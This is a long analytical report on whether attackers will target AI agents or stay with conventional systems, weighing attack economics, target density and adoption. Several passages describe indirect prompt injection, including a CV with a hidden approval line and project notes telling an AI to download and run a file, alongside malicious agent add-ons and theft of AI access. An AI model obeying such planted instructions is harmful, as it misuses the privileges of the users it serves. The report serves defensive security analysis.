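# Will attackers turn to AI agents or stay with conventional systems? Adoption, attack economics and base rates

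## What is being compared when we ask whether attackers will target AI agents?

Cyber attackers break into computer systems for money or secrets, to interrupt a service, or sometimes just to find out whether they can. They mostly attack servers, office networks, business software, email accounts and the employees who use them. Organisations are now adding *AI agents*, which are systems built on a language model that read outside content and take actions with tools, accounts or code. An agent that pays invoices or writes software has access that an attacker would want, and it can fail in ways that older software cannot. Anyone dividing a security budget between agents and conventional systems has to judge whether attackers will put much effort into agents or carry on with what already works.

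One simple answer is that attackers take the easiest way in, and that the easiest way in is old software and people. There is good evidence for this. In Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), which covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, 31% of breaches began with a software vulnerability, 16% with phishing and 13% with the abuse of login credentials. Microsoft (2026), summarising its own annual threat report, likewise lists people as a heavily exploited way in, even as AI changes the speed and scale of the deception. An attacker who can enter through an unpatched server has little reason to learn how to manipulate an agent. (Verizon's data end in November 2025, however, so they describe a period when fewer organisations had agents to attack.)

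The opposite answer is that attackers move to new technology before its defences mature. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C draws on the history of SQL injection, in which text typed into a web page runs as a command on the database behind it. Researchers first described the technique in the 1990s. Attacks peaked around 2010, when SQL databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites had protected themselves. David C warns that a similar wave of breaches may follow as developers build generative AI into most applications.

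That history suggests that attackers may turn to AI agents more slowly than people usually expect. A weakness can be serious and well understood for years before many criminals exploit it. More than a decade passed between the discovery and the peak, and during that time the *installed base* (the number of deployed systems of a given kind that an attacker could reach) grew.

### AI agents and conventional systems

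The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) uses a working definition in which an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding", the ordinary software that equips the model with tools.

A developer might ask a coding agent to fix a bug in a program and release the corrected version. The scaffolding passes this request to the model, along with the relevant files. The model produces text that names a next step, such as opening another file or running a command. The scaffolding carries out that step and adds the result to the model's next input. This loop repeats until the agent finishes the task or uses up its budget. The agent needs write access to the repository (the shared store of the company's code) and credentials for the cloud account where the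 program runs. It also reads a lot of text written by strangers, including bug reports, web pages and the documentation for other people's software.

Unlike a chatbot, an agent can act. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) describes most uses of language models as passive, meaning that the model answers a prompt and does nothing further in the world without human supervision. Hostile text that misleads a passive model produces a bad answer, which a person may or may not believe. If the coding agent reads the same text, it could change a program or copy a password before anyone has looked.

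For this reason, security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom recommend that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). Giving a coding agent the credentials for a live cloud account arguably already goes against that advice.

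*Conventional systems* are everything else that attackers already target: servers, network devices, business software, accounts and people, whether or not the organisation uses AI. The payroll server of an AI company is a conventional system, and so is its finance director's mailbox. A company that adopts agents therefore keeps nearly all of its old exposure and adds some new exposure.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

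The weakness most specific to agents is *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system whose developer has instructed a model to judge whether each CV meets the job requirements. A candidate with no access to that system hides a line of text in their CV telling the model to approve the application, and the model may treat the line as part of its instructions. Chhabra and colleagues distinguish this from direct prompt injection, where the attacker is the person typing to the model. In the indirect form, the attacker owns or supplies the outside content, and the user may be innocent.

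The consequences can be worse with a coding agent. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways into agent systems, describes a user who asks an assistant to find popular software projects and set one up. The assistant copies a project whose introductory notes include an instruction for AI systems to download and run a file. If the scaffolding puts those notes in the model's input unchecked and lets the model run commands freely, the attacker's program runs on the user's machine.

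Databases had a similar problem, and engineers largely solved it. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, so a developer can write a query that puts a visitor's text in a slot the engine will never execute. A language model has no such slot, because it receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's document as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and only predicts the next token. Developers can mark passages as data, or train the model to give real instructions priority over text that only looks like instructions. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed, but they don't create a boundary that the machine enforces. Chhabra and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers who adapted their text to the defence got past eight different defences about half the time.

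David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and prefers to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with real privileges that an outsider can manipulate into misusing them. Gavish (2026), who writes about Google's defense of its own products in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, also does not expect a one-time solution. Designers can still limit the damage. David C endorses a rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. Under this rule, the coding agent would have no cloud credentials while it reads a stranger's bug report, which is safe but makes the agent considerably less useful.

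None of this settles whether attackers will target agents. An attacker can profit from the weakness only if an agent reads the attacker's text, the agent holds something of value, and the result comes back in a usable form. A permanent flaw in a system that few attackers can reach, or that holds little of value, may cause fewer losses than a flaw with an available patch that thousands of companies have not installed.

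### Four kinds of attack under one name

Reports of "AI attacks" cover events that have little in common, so a total count is hard to interpret. It helps to separate them into four kinds.

Attacks on the model's behaviour make the model produce the wrong output or take the wrong action. Indirect prompt injection is the main example. Another is data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the model's training data. NIST counts both among the novel risks of agents and distinguishes them from risks that agents share with other software, such as a faulty login mechanism.

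Some attacks target the software and accounts around an agent rather than the model itself. An intruder may steal the secret key an agent uses to log in to other services, or tamper with an add-on it loads. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), this was the usual route in early 2026, when the leading models remained highly resistant to direct compromise and attackers targeted the libraries, connectors and configuration files around them. In February, for example, attackers distributed malicious add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent with extensive access to its user's computer. The add-ons contained hidden routines that ran unauthorised code, as a malicious browser extension might.

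Theft of AI access or computing power is also different because the attacker wants the AI service itself, which costs money to run and to use. Microsoft says attackers already steal "AI serving capacity". Google Threat Intelligence Group describes groups that register premium accounts automatically, exploit free trials and pool the accounts behind a relay. Google discusses this under "AI as a Tool" because the groups want the models for other attacks. This theft still belongs with attacks on AI systems because the AI provider bears the loss.

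Finally, some attackers use AI to help them attack conventional systems. Google's analysts have high confidence that criminals used an AI model to find and exploit a previously unknown flaw in a popular server administration tool. The flaw let an intruder who already had a valid password skip the second login check, and the criminals planned to use it on a mass scale. Verizon found that most of the malware and tools that attackers developed with AI used familiar techniques, and that less than 2.5% of the observations involved techniques with at most one known earlier example.

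This report classifies attacks by their target, regardless of the tools used. Manipulating a model, breaking into the software around it and stealing AI capacity all count as attacks on AI systems, but using AI to break into an ordinary server does not. NIST made the same choice when it asked for evidence on agent security and left out the misuse of agents to carry out cyberattacks. AI assistance can still affect which targets attackers choose, since it can make attacks on AI systems or conventional ones cheaper, but an AI-assisted break-in to an ordinary server is not evidence that attackers have started targeting agents.

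### The two groups of targets overlap

Agents and conventional systems are harder to separate than these definitions suggest, because an agent runs on conventional systems. The coding agent runs on a laptop or a server, logs in through ordinary accounts and depends on packages that volunteers maintain. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and are open to many of the same threats as other systems.

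A criminal group known as TeamPCP claimed responsibility for a March 2026 campaign that compromised several widely used software projects. According to Google, the group got in through corrupted packages and malicious code contributions, then planted a program that collected cloud keys and access tokens from the machines on which developers build their software. It made money from the stolen credentials through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. The compromised projects included LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to AI models from different providers, and Trivy, a security scanner with no particular connection to AI agents. Of these two, only the LiteLLM compromise counts as an attack on the software around AI systems by the definitions above, although the group used the same methods on both and sold the same kind of stolen credentials afterwards.

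The overlap can also raise the value of an ordinary break-in. The agencies describe a hypothetical company whose procurement agent has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An intruder needs no skill with AI to compromise a minor tool connected to the agent. Doing so gives the intruder the agent's privileges, which are enough to alter contracts and approve payments. The company notices late because the logs show a trusted agent at work.

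Attacks could therefore shift towards agents even if attackers keep their present methods, because those methods may lead them to agents. Counting how intrusions begin would miss this change, while counting every intrusion in which an agent was present would exaggerate it.

### Attackers and their motives

Attackers want different things, and a target that suits one may be worthless to another. Four motives cover most of the cases:

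- *Profit*: criminals who live from ransom, extortion, fraud or the sale of stolen access.
- *Espionage*: mostly states and groups working for them, who want particular information or a lasting foothold in particular networks.
- *Disruption*: people who want to interrupt a service or draw attention to a cause.
- *Experiment*: researchers, hobbyists and some criminals who probe a technology to learn what is possible.

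How common each motive appears depends heavily on who is counting and what they count. Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025) attributes at least 52% of attacks with a known motive to extortion or ransomware, and 4% to espionage alone. CERT-EU's *Threat Landscape Report 2025* puts espionage and "prepositioning" (gaining a foothold for later use) ahead of cybercrime for European Union institutions, at 38% of recorded activity compared with 30%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates EU-Wide Intrusions, says ENISA*, on a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, attributes 79% of attacks to politically motivated "hacktivists" and only 13% to profit-seekers. Hacktivists dominate that count because 77% of the incidents were floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a website, only 2% of which disrupted a service.

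Profit is the main motive in breaches where data left the organisation. In Verizon's industry figures, financial motives are more common than espionage in every sector listed except utilities, where espionage appears in 71% of breaches and financial motives in 36%.

Economic models of attack also fit profit-seeking attackers best. A criminal's costs and gains are both in money, so we can compare targets and predict when the criminal will change methods. The criminal can also switch targets freely, since a ransom from one company is as good as the same sum from any other. But a spy who wants the plans of a particular weapon has to attack someone who holds them. If the only practical way in is through an agent that hardly anyone else uses, a state may still pay to develop a method for that single case. People who experiment may be attracted by novelty itself, so the earliest recorded attacks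 on a new technology can come from those least interested in making money from it.

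## How do profit-seeking attackers choose their targets?

Security practitioners often say a system is only as strong as its *weakest link*, the easiest point of entry for an attacker. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* formalizes this idea by modeling how several people's efforts combine to protect something they share, such as a city wall. Suppose there are two builders. If all their work adds to the wall's strength, protection depends on the sum of their efforts (total effort). If the wall varies in height and the enemy crosses at the lowest point, it depends on the smaller effort (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, it depends on the larger effort (best shot).

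In the weakest-link case, which has the worst outlook, the builder who gains least from the wall relative to the burden of building it sets the level of protection for the whole city. Adding builders makes this worse, because a newcomer may find the work very burdensome.

A company that an attacker has singled out is in much the same position. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, in *Secure or Insure?*, point out that attackers who get past an organisation's outer defences can often use that foothold to go further, and that one weak password may be enough to let them in. On this view, every AI agent a company installs gives attackers another possible way in, and they will target the agent if it is easier to fool than the payroll server is to break into.

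This reasoning assumes that an attacker has already chosen the company and is looking for a way in. Most potential victims never receive that much attention.

### Why most people escape harm

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research ask why everyone isn't hacked every day. They cite a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. If attackers reliably found each person's weakest link, most of these people would lose control of their accounts. Yet fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked each year, according to estimates at the time.

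Part of the answer is that there are too few attackers. Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, notes that even two million attackers would have a thousand Internet users each. An attacker who wants to reach that many people can't study them one at a time, and has to pick a method and use it on all of them. Florêncio and Herley write the expected profit from a method in a form that simplifies to this:

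U = (1 − s) × (p₁G₁ + p₂G₂ + … + pₙGₙ) − C(n)

Here n is the number of people attacked, p₁ is the chance that the first person succumbs, G₁ is what the attacker gains if they do, and so on for everyone else. C(n) is the cost of attacking all n people, and s is the chance that a bank or other service provider stops the fraud. The attacker chooses the method with the highest U and rejects any method with a negative U.

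A person with a terrible password adds to an attacker's total gains, but perhaps not enough to pay for the failed attempts on everybody else. If the method loses money overall, no profit-seeking attacker will keep using it, so people with terrible passwords escape it too. Florêncio and Herley therefore compare the population's defence to Varian's total-effort case, in which some people free-ride on the efforts of others.

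Their best-known example is an attack on people who use their dog's name as their banking password. Suppose that 1% of people do this, that a program can discover the dog's name for 1% of people, and that it can discover the bank username for 1%. If these are independent, the attack opens one account per million people. If that account holds $100, the attacker earns $100 for researching a million people. If a hundred attackers have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each can expect $1.

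Grossklags and colleagues also model a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always compromises whoever has the lowest protection and leaves the rest alone. The careless do not escape in this game because the attacker already knows who they are, whereas Florêncio and Herley's attacker has to pay for an attack to find out.

Florêncio and Herley deliberately wrote about consumers, not companies. Companies are fewer, hold more money and publish more about themselves, so attackers single them out more often. But a criminal group still has limited staff, and if a method works on one company in ten thousand, the group has to earn enough from that company to cover the cost of the other 9,999 attempts, or avoid making them.

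### The profit condition

Herley reduces the attacker's problem to one inequality:

E{G} − C > 0

E{G} is the average gain from an attack, including failed attempts. C is the cost, which includes finding victims, breaking in and *monetisation*, or turning unauthorised access into money. An attack that always succeeds can still be unprofitable if the access is worth little or finding victims takes too long.

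C is above zero even when a program carries out most of the attack. The program needs servers, maintenance and a supply of new victims, and someone still has to collect the money. Herley argues that if attacks cost nothing, attackers would attack every target continuously, and we would have to explain why there is so little spam.

What matters most is how the cost grows with the number of targets. Herley calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of targets raises the total cost very little:

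C(2N) ≪ 2·C(N)

The cost of phishing by mass email grows much more slowly than the number of targets. According to Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, sending ten million phishing emails costs hardly more than sending five million once the attacker has the infrastructure. The same is true of worms, viruses and "drive-by downloads", in which a web page attacks the browser of anyone who visits it. For all other attacks, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. For example, a criminal who researches victims before writing to them has to repeat that research for each one.

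A scalable attack that reaches millions of people is hard to hide, so it alerts defenders and attracts competitors. Most types of attack aren't scalable, because at least one step needs a person's attention for each target.

### Why a targeted attacker needs visible, concentrated value

A *targeted* attacker, who spends effort on each victim, reaches far fewer people than a spammer with the same budget. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) gives the example of a documented spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in about $2,800. Suppose the campaign only broke even, so it also cost $2,800. On that budget, an attacker who put one hour of work at the US minimum wage into each person could reach 386 people. They would have to earn about 900,000 times as much per person attacked to match the spammer's income.

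A better success rate can't close a gap of that size. Herley cites an experiment in which 16% of people fell for generic phishing emails and 72% fell for personalised ones, 4.5 times as many. The same increase in the spam campaign's success rate would have justified spending a few thousandths of a cent more on each email, enough to pay for automation but not for anyone's time.

The targeted attacker therefore has to find victims who are worth much more than average. If a mass attacker reaches 10,000 times as many people, a targeted attacker who takes 1,000 times as much from each victim still needs ten times the success rate to earn as much. Targeting is feasible only if value is concentrated in a few targets and visible, so that the attacker can tell which ones they are. Wealth is concentrated, and Florêncio and Herley note in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-Crime Surveys* that the top 1% of Americans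 control about a third of the country's wealth. An attacker who could reach only one person in a hundred would do much better by choosing those people than by choosing at random.

Wealth alone is an imperfect measure of a good target, though, because the attacker also has to get in and extract the money. The names of the world's richest people are public, but attacking them is not a sure way to get rich. Similarly, an attacker can easily find the largest firms, but it is harder to find out which of them have a weak point and would pay a ransom.

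### Getting paid

Herley reviewed what an ordinary person's computer offers a criminal and found that it offers little. Banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves recruit "money mules", who receive stolen money and send it on irreversibly. A mule can make only one or two transfers before the payments start to bounce. The number of mules limits the business more than the number of stolen passwords does, which may explain reports that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. Hijacked computers are not worth much either. According to Herley, a network of them that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned its owners $2.7 million.

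These figures are more than a decade old, and ransomware has since changed the economics of attacks. Herley mentioned it only briefly, as an attack that works best on people without good backups. Extortion now accounts for a large share of attacks with a known motive, according to Microsoft's figures. It avoids much of the difficulty Herley described because the victim has a reason to pay the criminal directly. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), which describes prototype ransomware run by a language model, puts average payouts above $2 million by 2025 and reports that gangs prefer high-profile targets to many small ones.

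An attacker who takes control of an AI agent also has to find a way to make money from it. If the agent holds ordinary cloud keys, the attacker can sell them through existing channels, much as TeamPCP passed its stolen credentials to ransomware and extortion groups. An agent that pays invoices could send money to the wrong account, but the bank may reverse the payment. An agent that only summarises documents might be worth nothing to a criminal unless the documents could be used for blackmail.

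### Finding viable targets

A *viable target* is one that would succumb to an attack and yield more than the attack costs. The *density* of viable targets, d, is the fraction of the population that is viable. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) uses density to work out when an attacker can afford to attack everyone.

Let G now stand for the net gain from a viable target and C for the money lost on a target that isn't viable. Attacking everyone earns G from a fraction d of the population and loses C on the rest, so it pays if dG > (1 − d)C, which rearranges to:

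d > C / (G + C)

Each success has to bring in 99 times the cost of a failure if 1% of the population is viable, and 9,999 times if only 1 in 10,000 is.

An attacker who can't meet this condition has to choose targets by some observable sign, such as their industry, their size or the software they run. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a target showing the sign is viable. It is easiest to use in the form of odds. Let L be the number of times more common the sign is among viable targets than among the others. Then:

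odds that a target with the sign is viable = L × d / (1 − d)

Suppose the attacker needs a fraction T of attacks to succeed. The odds must then be at least T / (1 − T), so the sign must satisfy:

L ≥ [T / (1 − T)] × [(1 − d) / d]

When T and d are both small, the right-hand side is close to T/d, which is the form that Herley gives. An attacker who needs one success in 20 attacks, in a population where 1 in 10,000 is viable, needs a sign that is about 500 times as common among viable targets as among the rest. (The exact figure is 526.)

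Few signs are that good. Herley compares the attacker's task with medical screening, where mammograms flag about 94% of women who have cancer and 6.5% of those who don't. A positive result is about 14.5 times as common among women with cancer as among those without it. Reaching that accuracy took decades of research and a very large number of known cases.

Herley also gives an example of how quickly a sign loses its value as density falls, but his arithmetic needs a correction. He writes that a sign that gives a 90% chance of finding a viable target when d is 0.01 gives only a 0.09% chance when d is 0.00001. He assumes that the chance falls in proportion to density, in this case a thousandfold, but that approximation holds only while the chance is small, and 90% is not small. The exact calculation uses odds. At a density of 0.01, the odds are 1 to 99 without the sign and 9 to 1 with it, so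 L must be 9 × 99 = 891. At a density of 0.00001, the odds with the sign are 891 × 0.00001 / 0.99999, or about 0.0089, which is a chance of about 0.9%. An attacker using the sign would therefore find one viable target in about 113 attempts, whereas Herley's figure implies one in about 1,100. The chance falls about a hundredfold, but his general point still holds, since few attackers could tolerate 112 failures for every success.

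When the density of viable targets falls, the attacker has fewer of them to attack, and a larger share of those are not worth pursuing because they are too hard to distinguish from non-viable targets. In one of Herley's examples, a success earns nine times what an attack costs, and the attacker can rank a viable target above a non-viable one 90% of the time. The most profitable strategy succeeds against 8.18% of the population when 10% is viable, but only 0.34% when 1% is viable. A tenfold drop in density therefore reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

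Pursuing rare but very valuable targets doesn't entirely solve this problem, because attackers can run out of money before finding one. Suppose one attack in 1,000 succeeds and each attempt costs $20. An attacker with $10,000 can make 500 attempts, and has about a 60% chance of spending it all without finding a victim. That attacker also can't tell whether the plan was bad or just unlucky. Learning which signs predict success requires a good number of past victims, and an attacker has too few of them when victims are rare.

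### How this applies to AI agents

A profitable attack on a company's agent requires several conditions to hold at once. Suppose, for illustration, that one company in ten runs an agent that reads text from strangers, that one in ten of those agents can reach something an attacker could turn into money, and that one in ten of those would follow the attacker's instructions and deliver a usable result. Only one company in 1,000 is then a viable target. If the attack works only on a particular agent product that one company in 100 uses, that figure replaces the initial one in ten, and the share of viable targets falls to one in 10,000.

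The table compares these cases with an old server flaw that makes one company in 100 viable. All three densities are invented, and the other columns follow from the formulas above.

| Illustrative case | Density of viable targets | How much more common a sign must be among viable targets, for 1 success in 20 | Net gain per success needed to attack everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old server flaw | 1 in 100 | 5 times | 99 times the cost of a failure |
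| Common type of agent | 1 in 1,000 | 53 times | 999 times |
| Rare type of agent | 1 in 10,000 | 526 times | 9,999 times |

An attacker might look for companies that advertise jobs for AI engineers. If 80% of viable companies do so, compared with 10% of the others, the sign is eight times as common among viable companies. If the same sign applied to the server flaw, about one attack in 13 would succeed, which would be good enough. For the rare agent, about one in 1,250 would succeed. If each attempt took a day of work, the attacker would work for more than three years per victim.

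Servers also tend to be easier to observe than AI agents. A server on the Internet answers anyone who connects to it, and the reply often reveals what software it runs. An agent that works inside a company may have no public address, and an outsider may not know that it exists, let alone which accounts it can use.

However, some agents are easy to spot, so density matters much less for them. A customer-service agent talks to strangers on the company's website, and a coding agent may leave recognisable files in a public repository. If such a file appeared at 90% of viable companies and 0.1% of the others, it would be 900 times as common among viable ones, and an attacker who targeted only companies with the file would succeed in about one attack in 12, even for the rare agent. A file that only shows that a company uses an agent would probably be less informative than this, because many companies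 with the file would have nothing worth stealing or would resist the attack.

Variety among agents also protects them. In Herley's example, splitting the viable targets into 20 equal groups that each need a different attack reduces the share of viable targets an attacker can profitably reach from 34% to about 2%. Companies connect their agents to different tools and give them different permissions, so a method that works on one may need rewriting for the next. Targets that share a weakness form a larger pool, which is one reason a product's popularity matters to attackers.

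### Instructions left on a public page

With indirect prompt injection, attackers can avoid searching for targets by placing instructions on a public web page and waiting for agents to read them. As with a drive-by download, the page costs about the same whether a hundred agents read it or a million, and agents that ignore the instructions add no expense.

Nigerian email scammers also let their victims select themselves. Herley argues that they tell absurd stories on purpose, so that sceptical people drop out before the correspondence begins. Sending the first email takes little effort, but corresponding with everyone who answers takes a lot. A hidden instruction selects AI agents in a similar way, because the agents that report back to the attacker have already followed it.

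The attacker still has to succeed and get paid. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents read the page a million times and follow the instructions in 1% of cases. Of those 10,000 agents, one in 100 has access to something the attacker can use, and the attacker makes $300 from one in ten of those. That comes to $3,000 from ten victims. If developing the text and getting it in front of agents cost $5,000, the attacker has lost money. With ten million readings, the same text would earn $30,000 at little extra cost. Whether this attack pays therefore depends heavily on how many agents read the text.

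The attacker also has to write the text without knowing which agents will read it. Instructions to approve a payment won't work on an agent with no access to payments, so the attacker has to request something that many agents can do. Because the page is public, the companies that make the agents can also find it, and may then protect all their customers at once.

A person who wants to influence one particular agent has an easier task. A job applicant who hides a line of text in a CV knows which system will read it and wants an interview, so the applicant doesn't have to search for a target or turn the result into money. This kind of small-scale cheating has much better economics than most organised crime.

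### Cheaper attacks with language models

Herley's division between scalable and targeted attacks depends on the cost of human attention, which language models may reduce. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue that attackers have had to choose between reaching many people and tailoring attacks to each person, and that language models could let them do both. For example, an attacker could use a model to read everything on each hijacked computer and find what its owner would pay most to keep private.

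Carlini and colleagues tested part of this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and just under 70% of the items it flagged were correct. A language model found more than 600, with over 95% correct. The conventional tool cost $1.50 to run and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, so the extra passwords were worth the money only if each would bring in more than about 40 cents. These were the models of May 2025, and Carlini and colleagues expected the price to keep falling. *Ransomware 3.0* reports that each complete run of its prototype used about 70 cents' worth of a commercial model, not counting any other expenses, and argues that automation could make smaller victims profitable.

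Cheaper attempts lower the density of viable targets that an attacker needs. If an attack earns $2,000 from each viable target and costs $20 per attempt, attacking everyone is profitable only if more than about one target in 100 is viable. At 20 cents per attempt, one in 10,000 is enough. That would make it worthwhile to attack rare agents, but also small companies with old servers that weren't worth attacking before. Cheaper attempts therefore weaken the argument that low density protects agents, but they don't give attackers a particular reason to prefer agents. They also do less to help attackers collect the money where a bank can reverse the payment or someone has to recruit a money mule.

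### Attackers who don't need a profit

This reasoning assumes that attackers want money and have a fair idea of the odds. Real criminals can be wrong about the odds, and their errors multiply. In one of Herley's examples, an attacker overestimates the density of viable targets by a factor of ten and the gain by a factor of five, and expects to recognise viable targets 99% of the time instead of the true 90%. The attacker then earns nearly 7,000 times less than planned. Such a campaign should not last, but some attacks will happen before it ends, so a few early attacks on agents would not show that attacking agents is profitable.

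Spies don't need to make a profit. Florêncio and Herley exclude them from their model, along with people motivated by revenge, curiosity or fame. When a spy wants one particular ministry's documents, the density of viable targets elsewhere is irrelevant and the weakest-link view applies again. Cost still has some influence, because when Varian adds an attacker to his model, the attacker gives up if the cost of effort, relative to the benefit, is higher for him than for the defender. A spy who could get the documents either through an AI agent or with a phishing email will probably send the email.

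Vandals and experimenters often want only to gain access. Herley notes that a defaced web page or a few screenshots are enough for someone who only wants recognition. Someone who tricks a company's agent into publishing an embarrassing message doesn't have to find a buyer for it.

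## Why do attackers keep old methods, and what makes them switch?

Most profit-seeking attackers already have a method that earns money. A gang that breaks into unpatched servers has working tools, people who know how to use them and buyers for what it steals. It would have to rebuild much of this to attack AI agents instead. Whether it switches depends on how long the old method keeps working and how much the new one costs to develop.

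### Closing one opening at a time

Böhme and Moore (2010) describe a contest that they call the iterated weakest link. A defender protects something valuable against a number of threats, each of which has its own defence. The defender knows the price of every defence but can only estimate what each attack would cost an attacker, whereas the attacker knows these costs exactly. The contest runs in rounds:

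1. The defender decides which threats to block, if any.
2. The attacker picks the cheapest attack that is still open and carries it out if it is profitable.
3. The defender, who now knows where the weakest link was, can block that attack in the next round.
4. The attacker moves on to the next cheapest attack, until none of those left is profitable.

Defenders may misjudge the order of attacks by cost. A company that blocks the two attacks it believes are cheapest may expect attackers to try the third on its list next, when the fourth is cheaper.

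In Böhme and Moore's example, a defender faces 25 threats and loses $25,000 to each successful attack. The defender expects the cheapest attack to cost the attacker $15,000, the next $16,000, and so on. A defender who is certain of these costs blocks the first 11 and suffers no attacks, because the twelfth would cost $26,000 and the attacker gains only what the defender loses. The table shows what happens as the defender becomes less certain, where σ is the typical size of the errors in the defender's estimates.

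| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences bought if the defender can buy only once | Rounds with an attack | Defences bought at the start if the defender can add more later | Rounds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 0% | 11 | 0% |
| 1 | 12 | 2.4% | 9 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 7 | 15.7% |
| 8 | 0 | 100% | 3 | 32.7% |

A defender who can buy defences only once gives up on defending when uncertainty is high, because the money would probably go on the wrong ones. A defender who can add defences later starts with fewer and adds others when attacks show they are needed. At an uncertainty level of σ = 1, the second defender suffers more attacks but gets a 52.8% return on security spending, compared with 31.2% for the first.

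A company that doesn't know where its agents rank among its weak points may therefore be right to wait before spending heavily to protect them. But waiting works in this model because each attack is visible and costs only a fortieth of the $1 million asset. Waiting would be a bad plan if a single attack on an agent could empty the company's accounts, or if the agent's logs would show nothing unusual afterward. Böhme and Moore also count only the defender's own losses, so waiting may be reasonable for the company and still harm its customers.

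### Card fraud after chip and PIN

Böhme and Moore's main example is British payment cards. Shops used to check a customer's signature, which a thief could forge, and criminals could copy a card's magnetic stripe onto a blank card. British banks then moved to cards with a chip and a PIN. As the banks expected, losses from lost and stolen cards fell within the UK, and fraud in shops declined.

The banks did not foresee how quickly criminals would adapt. Criminals kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money from cash machines abroad that lacked the new protection. They also used stolen card details for remote purchases, where the shop never sees the card. Losses from these purchases rose far above the banks' forecasts, so many banks gave customers devices that check the PIN for online transactions too.

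The change has lasted. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reports that losses to counterfeit cards fell by 95% over twenty years, which suggests that cloned cards eventually became much less useful abroad too. But remote purchase fraud caused losses of £423.5 million in 2025, according to Computer Weekly. Some of those losses would have occurred even without chip and PIN, because online shopping grew enormously over the same period and gave criminals more to steal.

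Criminals have also turned to persuading people to make payments themselves. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) reports record losses from purchase, investment and romance scams. In their foreword, BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin, which sell fraud detection, write that malware and remote access have declined as criminals exploit human behaviour instead of technical flaws.

In each case, the criminals moved to a weakness they already knew how to exploit. If companies secure their servers, attackers may likewise turn to employees and passwords before trying AI agents.

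### Why a mass attacker waits

Böhme and Moore's attacker can use any attack immediately. In practice, someone first has to write an *exploit*, a program that takes advantage of a particular software flaw. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines what happens when this involves a large *fixed cost*, the money and effort spent developing a method before using it on anyone. After that, keeping the exploit in use takes very little money or effort, since software can automatically disguise it from antivirus programs.

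The number of machines open to the exploit shrinks as their owners install patches or other protection. If N is the total number of machines, θ the fraction that have the flaw at the start and λ the rate at which owners protect them, the number still open after time t is:

N × θ × e^(−λt)

The attacker can add a second exploit at any time, but it brings in extra money only from machines that the first one can't reach. Call the number of these machines M, the income from each machine per month r, and the cost of developing the exploit C. On average, a machine stays open for 1/λ months. If we ignore the model's discount for income that arrives later, the new exploit is worth developing when:

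M × r / λ > C

Suppose a machine earns the attacker $1 a month and stays open for six months on average, and a new exploit costs $3,000. To make a profit, the new exploit has to work on more than 500 machines that the old one can't reach. If it works on 10,000 machines but the old one already worked on 9,800 of them, it adds only 200 and loses money. An exploit that works on only 1,000 machines would be profitable if the old one worked on none of them.

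Mass attackers should therefore rarely develop a second exploit for the same version of a program, because it would reach no new machines. They should also prefer flaws that are easy to exploit.

The model is less useful for predicting how long attackers will wait. *The Work-Averse Cyber Attacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams), an earlier version of the study, shows that an attacker who faces a single decision of this kind should put off an unprofitable exploit indefinitely. The model gives a definite date only under the assumption that the attacker acts once the further profit from waiting falls below the income from one machine. Records of real attacks are therefore a better guide to the length of the delay.

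### Two years of the same attacks

In July 2013, Allodi and colleagues collected records from the security company Symantec covering more than one million computers for up to three years each. When Symantec's software detected an attack, it logged a signature, which the researchers matched to the flaw the attacker was trying to exploit. They then paired attacks on the same computers, producing about two million records. Each record gives the flaws used in the first and second attacks and the number of days between the attacks.

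No one outside a criminal group can see when it decides to develop a new exploit, so the researchers used the time between two attacks as a substitute. For each length of time, they compared how often the second attack used the same flaw as the first and how often it used a different one.

Attacks on the old flaw were more common until the gap between two attacks reached about 800 days. At 1,000 days, the second attack still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases. The earlier version of the study estimates that a complete replacement took three to four years.

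Allodi and colleagues also tested the prediction that attackers rarely write two exploits for the same version of a program. It held for most types of software, although the results for servers were unclear. Internet Explorer was an exception only because of a single pair of flaws, and the expected pattern returned when the researchers removed that pair. The published code for one exploit was essentially a rearranged copy of the code for the other, so the second took almost no work to develop. The exception supports the model, because it shows attackers adding a new exploit when the fixed cost is close to zero.

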